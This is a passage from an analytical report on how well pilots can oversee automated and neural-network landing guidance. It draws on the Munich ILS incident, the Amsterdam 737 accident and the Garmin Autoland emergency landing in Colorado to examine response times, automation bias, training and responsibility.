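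Visibility was 2,000 m and the cloud base was 300 feet. The airline's manual recommended an automatic landing in such weather, but the airport spaced aircraft widely enough to protect the ILS signal only when the weather was worse. The crew knew the signal was unprotected but did not tell the controller that they planned to land automatically. If they had, the controller would have kept the regional jet on the ground.

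The BFU reconstructed the landing from the flight recorders.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:09:02 | Localiser signal becomes irregular, at about 110 feet |
| 12:09:10 | Signal starts to drift steadily, at about 30 feet, roughly when the crew notices that something is wrong |
| 12:09:16 | Left main wheels touch down, and the captain apparently presses the go-around button |
| 12:09:18 | Captain starts to press the right rudder pedal |
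| 12:09:23 | Co-pilot also presses the pedal, and the aircraft leaves the runway |
| 12:09:26 | Autopilot disengages |

The aircraft then turned back, crossed the runway and stopped on the grass on the other side. The disturbance began below the cloud base, so the pilots could probably see the runway throughout. They had no warning, because all three onboard receivers picked up the same distorted signal and their readings matched. The autopilot has a monitor for localiser interference, but it evidently did not reject the signal.

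Unlike the Amsterdam crew, the pilots noticed the problem before touchdown and were prepared for it. The captain had planned an automatic go-around, but he pressed the go-around button at about the moment a main wheel touched the ground, when the aircraft disables that mode. His rudder input had no effect either, because the autopilot was still engaged. Pressing the disconnect switch on the control column would have given him control of the rudder at once. The BFU found that he did not disconnect in time because he expected the automatic go-around to work.

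The Munich incident partly supports adding a camera. A working vision system would not have shared the localiser's error, and comparing the two could have warned the crew some seconds earlier. But a camera could equally have been wrong while the ILS was right, and the crew would have had a few seconds before touchdown to work out which to believe.

### The time available

An airliner at 140 knots covers 72 m per second. Flying from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, the range of the LARD 2.0 images, takes it

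5,720 / 72 ≈ 79 seconds

A light aircraft at 75 knots takes about 82 seconds to cover the 1.7 nautical miles over which Daedalean's system gives guidance. The pilot would have ample time to catch an error present from the start, but an error can appear at any point, and a later one leaves less time.

The two investigations show how much of this time a crew can use up. In Amsterdam, 33 seconds passed between the speed falling below its target and full thrust, and nine of those came after an unmistakable warning. In Munich, 14 seconds passed between the first disturbance and the captain's first attempt to respond. Investigators study the cases in which the response came too late, so these crews are not typical. A pilot with nothing else to do might need only a few seconds, but an assessment that relies on the pilot has to allow for slow responses as well as average ones.

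The table applies the Amsterdam times to an airliner at 140 knots. The last column gives the angle, seen from the threshold, that corresponds to flying 20 m too low.

| Error appears at | Time until 280 m | Left after 9 s, with a warning | Left after 33 s, without one | Angle of a 20 m height error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 79 s | 70 s | 46 s | 0.2° |
| 3,000 m | 38 s | 29 s | 5 s | 0.4° |
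| 2,000 m | 24 s | 15 s | None | 0.6° |
| 1,000 m | 10 s | 1 s | None | 1.1° |

A crew can still go around from 280 m, where an aircraft on the correct path is about 100 feet above the runway. But an aircraft 20 m too low is only about 33 feet up at that point and, at its normal rate of descent, less than three seconds from the ground.

The last column shows a trade-off that partly favours the pilot. An error of 20 m is hard to see far from the runway, where there is time to find it, and becomes obvious close in, when little time is left. Errors that appear at 1,000 to 3,000 m are probably the hardest to deal with. The view outside also looks normal for the few seconds the autopilot takes to fly the aircraft onto a wrong path.

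If an error appears one nautical mile out, the pilot of the light aircraft has 34 seconds before guidance ends, almost exactly the time the Amsterdam crew took. Daedalean's guidance stops 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold, leaving the pilot about 14 seconds to fly by eye before reaching the runway. This is an advantage because the pilot has to look outside on every approach, even when nothing seems wrong. A system that guided the aircraft to touchdown would lack this protection.

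### Why silent errors are easy to miss

People who watch a dependable machine can develop complacency, which means checking it less carefully because it has nearly always worked. They can also show automation bias, which means giving its output more weight than other evidence, either by acting on wrong advice or by overlooking a problem because no alarm has sounded.

The safety targets can themselves encourage complacency. In the earlier illustrative calculation for advice to a pilot, the guidance was dangerously wrong on one approach in 100, and the monitor missed one of these errors in 1,000. A pilot who flew 10,000 approaches in a career would see about 100 errors with a warning and have about a 10% chance of ever meeting one without. That pilot's experience would probably suggest that the system always gives a warning when it is wrong. A better monitor would strengthen this impression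 and leave the pilot less prepared for an error without a warning.

A steady error gives the pilot little to notice. Suppose the autopilot flies a path of 2.8 degrees instead of 3. At 140 knots the aircraft descends at about 690 feet per minute instead of 740. A ten-knot change in the headwind has the same effect, so the difference would hardly make a pilot suspicious. As in Amsterdam, the pilot would have to notice that an expected change had not happened, in this case that the runway was not taking on its usual shape. A narrow or sloping runway makes this harder because it looks different even from the correct path.

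An angular error this small would matter little by the time guidance ended. Errors that start small and grow, as the loss of speed did in Amsterdam, are more dangerous because each new reading looks much like the previous one.

Two simulated crashes that followed a spoken assistant's wrong answers suggest that wrong advice can also override a pilot's own judgement. Those pilots had asked for the advice, whereas needles on a display appear whether or not the pilot asks for them.

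### The King Air in Colorado

The first emergency use of Garmin's Autoland, on 20 December 2025, left two healthy pilots overseeing the system. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. The aircraft had left Aspen with no passengers and lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. According to The Air Current, Autoland can activate itself after a sustained emergency descent. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed.

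The pilots could apparently have taken back control. Chris Townsley, chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that they were ready to fly manually if the system malfunctioned. He said they left it engaged because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know what had caused the loss of pressure. He also described the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)", so the crew could not use only part of it.

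This is the operator's explanation of its own pilots' decision, and an investigator's report would be stronger evidence. Garmin confirmed the activation and the landing, but its statements don't address the question. King Air Magazine quotes the company as calling this the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency". The FAA's statement, as reported by Good Morning America (2025), mentions only that the pilot lost communication with air traffic control and that the system was activated. The AVweb headline *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* slightly overstates the crew's role, because by the operator's account the system activated itself and the crew decided to leave it on.

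The decision seems reasonable. Loss of cabin pressure can impair judgement, and pilots who are unsure of their own condition have good reason to rely on a working machine. EASA's introduction to Autoland warns against using it when the pilot is fully capable of landing, but these pilots could not be sure they would stay capable.

The flight provides little evidence of how well pilots oversee automation, because the system made no reported error for them to catch. It does show how much the comparison depends on the weather. In cloud, the crew could check speed, height and the satellite-based path, but could not see the runway. With camera guidance, neither the crew nor the camera would have seen it.

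### How much credit the pilot deserves

The case for counting the pilot as a safeguard is strongest in the conditions Daedalean chose, daylight and good visibility. A pilot looking through the windscreen does not rely on the camera and can use knowledge that the network lacks, such as that an aircraft should not land on a river. A pilot can also respond to failures that engineers did not foresee. Crews already oversee autopilots that follow ILS signals, which can also be wrong without warning, as in Munich. It would be inconsistent to count the crew as a safeguard for those autopilots but not for a neural network.

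The record of the 737's altimeter fault gives this position some support. Crews caught the problem in four of five cases, counting the accident and the four similar incidents. But treated as independent trials, these cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the chance of a miss. Five cases are too few to show that pilots miss at most 1% of errors, the figure implied by the limits for the lightest aeroplanes, let alone the 0.01% implied for transport aircraft. The list also leaves out any flight on which the crew noticed nothing but landed safely.

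The pilot is also less independent of the camera than the argument assumes. Haze, low sun and dusk make a runway harder for both to see, so the pilot is most likely to miss an error in the conditions that most often cause one. The earlier formula for common causes also applies to a human monitor, and in it even a 1% overlap between the network's errors and the monitor's misses dominated the result.

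Comparing the network with ILS guidance is also of limited use, because regulators have standard models of ILS errors but not of neural-network errors. Airports can also prevent some ILS errors, as Munich would have done by holding the regional jet, but controllers cannot stop a shadow on the runway from misleading the network.

A fair assessment would give the pilot credit for catching some errors and not others. A pilot in good visibility should nearly always reject guidance to a river or the wrong runway, so rating such an error as major seems justified. The pilot deserves little credit or none when the guidance is wrong but smooth and plausible, or when it goes wrong in the last 20 seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues put both kinds of error into a single failure condition. Splitting it would let an applicant keep the lower rating for errors where a crew can help, and would show which errors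 the monitor has to catch alone.

### Training and manual skill

After the Munich incident, Singapore Airlines added simulator exercises on localiser deviations below 50 feet and on going around after the aircraft has switched to ground mode. The airline's three 777 simulators already disabled the go-around button on the ground, as the real aircraft does, so crews could have practised such a go-around before. The manual had also told crews to guard the controls and be ready to disengage the autopilot, but this was evidently not enough to make disconnecting it the captain's first reaction.

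Training can only cover failures that somebody knows about. In 2004 Boeing added a warning about faulty radio altimeters to a guide that crews consult before departure, but not to the handbook they use in flight. Boeing told the Dutch Safety Board that a checklist for abnormal situations must start from a readily identifiable failure, and this fault triggered no alert. The same objection would apply to a network that misplaces a runway corner with high confidence, because a crew can't start a checklist for an error that nobody has noticed.

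Pilots can still learn a network's known weaknesses. For Daedalean's system these would include parallel runways, fading light and wrong runway widths in the database. Instructors could also insert errors without notice during ordinary simulator sessions, which would give pilots some experience of failures they may never meet in service. Dekker is sceptical of any advice that amounts to telling crews to distrust the machine and watch it more closely. In his view such advice conflicts with decades of research and still lets a single failure lead to an accident. He has a good case, since a design change such as having the autothrottle compare both altimeters would have protected even a distracted crew.

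The pilot needs manual skill both to recognise a bad approach and to take over from one. A pilot who judges every approach by eye has a clear sense of how the runway should look at each stage. If pilots rely mostly on guidance instead, that sense will presumably weaken, along with their ability to land by hand. Neither accident is evidence of this. The Amsterdam first officer had only 44 hours on the 737, so he had barely had time to lose any skill on it, and the BFU considered both Munich pilots experienced enough. An airline could reduce the risk cheaply by having pilots fly some approaches with the guidance hidden and then compare the recorded paths with it.

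### Fewer pilots, or none

In reduced-crew operations, one pilot does the work that two do now, for part or all of a flight. Camera guidance could make this easier by taking over some of the work of landing, but one person would still have to handle the flying tasks and monitor the guidance.

The two accidents suggest different conclusions about the value of extra pilots. In Amsterdam the third pilot, an observer, spotted the altimeter fault, but all three missed the falling speed. The checklist occupied everyone, and the captain asked the observer to pass on its last item, an instruction to the cabin crew. Extra people do not help much if the same task distracts them all. In Munich, one pilot alone might have taken longer to stop the aircraft's swing to the left. The autopilot disengaged only after both pilots had pressed the rudder pedal, and the recorded forces peaked at 41 pounds on the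 co-pilot's side and 23 on the captain's.

Single-pilot operation also removes the second pilot's check on the first. If the hazard assessment for a two-pilot aircraft assumes that one pilot will notice what the other misses, an operator cannot apply its figures to a single-pilot aircraft. The aircraft must also be able to land if the pilot is incapacitated. Nobody would then be overseeing the guidance, so the catastrophic rating for that case would apply again. The landing system would therefore need the same assurance as an autonomous one, however rarely it flew without an overseer.

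AVweb reports that EASA's first proposed rules set general standards for human factors as well as AI assurance. The agency's draft guidance allows for a user who is elsewhere or absent. Money.ro, a Romanian business news site, reports that EASA is also considering principles for future guidance under which operators should be able to understand an AI system's recommendations and have the right to intervene and cancel an automated decision.

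The Munich case shows that a right to intervene is not sufficient. The pilots had full authority throughout and used it, but one control was disabled and the other was ineffective while the autopilot was engaged. To protect crews in that situation, an objective would have to require an override that works in every mode, with the same action, in the time available. An applicant could test this in a simulator by measuring the time from the first sign of an error until the pilot actually has control.

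### Responsibility after an accident

Money.ro also describes a survey of aviation professionals that EASA carried out in 2024 and 2025. Respondents accepted AI for analysis and assistance but were concerned about legal responsibility and human control, and wanted clear rules for both. EASA planned a survey of the public for 2026, with five scenarios that include aircraft that taxi by themselves and the automatic landing of drones. The results of the public survey will not determine whether any system gets approval.

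The Dutch Safety Board notes that, by convention, the captain is ultimately responsible for completing the flight safely. Accident investigators try to prevent future accidents, and the BFU expressly does not apportion blame or legal liability. Their findings nevertheless show how many people can contribute to an accident. In the Amsterdam accident, these included the controllers who turned the aircraft in too high, the designers of the autothrottle, the crew, and the airline, which had treated its altimeter faults as a technical problem rather than a safety problem.

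An instruction in the manual to monitor the guidance at all times may move legal responsibility to the pilot, but it does not make the pilot better at detecting errors. If a manufacturer obtained a lower assurance level by assuming that crews would notice a certain error, and a competent crew then missed it, the manufacturer's assumption failed too. Courts and regulators may well see it differently, and their views could vary by country. It would help if the safety case listed which errors the pilot is expected to catch, from what information and within how many seconds, so that after an accident everyone could compare the assumption with what happened.

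To reconstruct a camera-guided landing, investigators would also need the images, the network's outputs, the monitor's decisions and the display as the pilot saw it. The BFU could reconstruct the Munich landing because the flight recorder held the localiser signals, the pedal forces and the autopilot's state. Automatic messages are a poor substitute for such records. During the Colorado landing, Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio while two conscious pilots sat at the controls.
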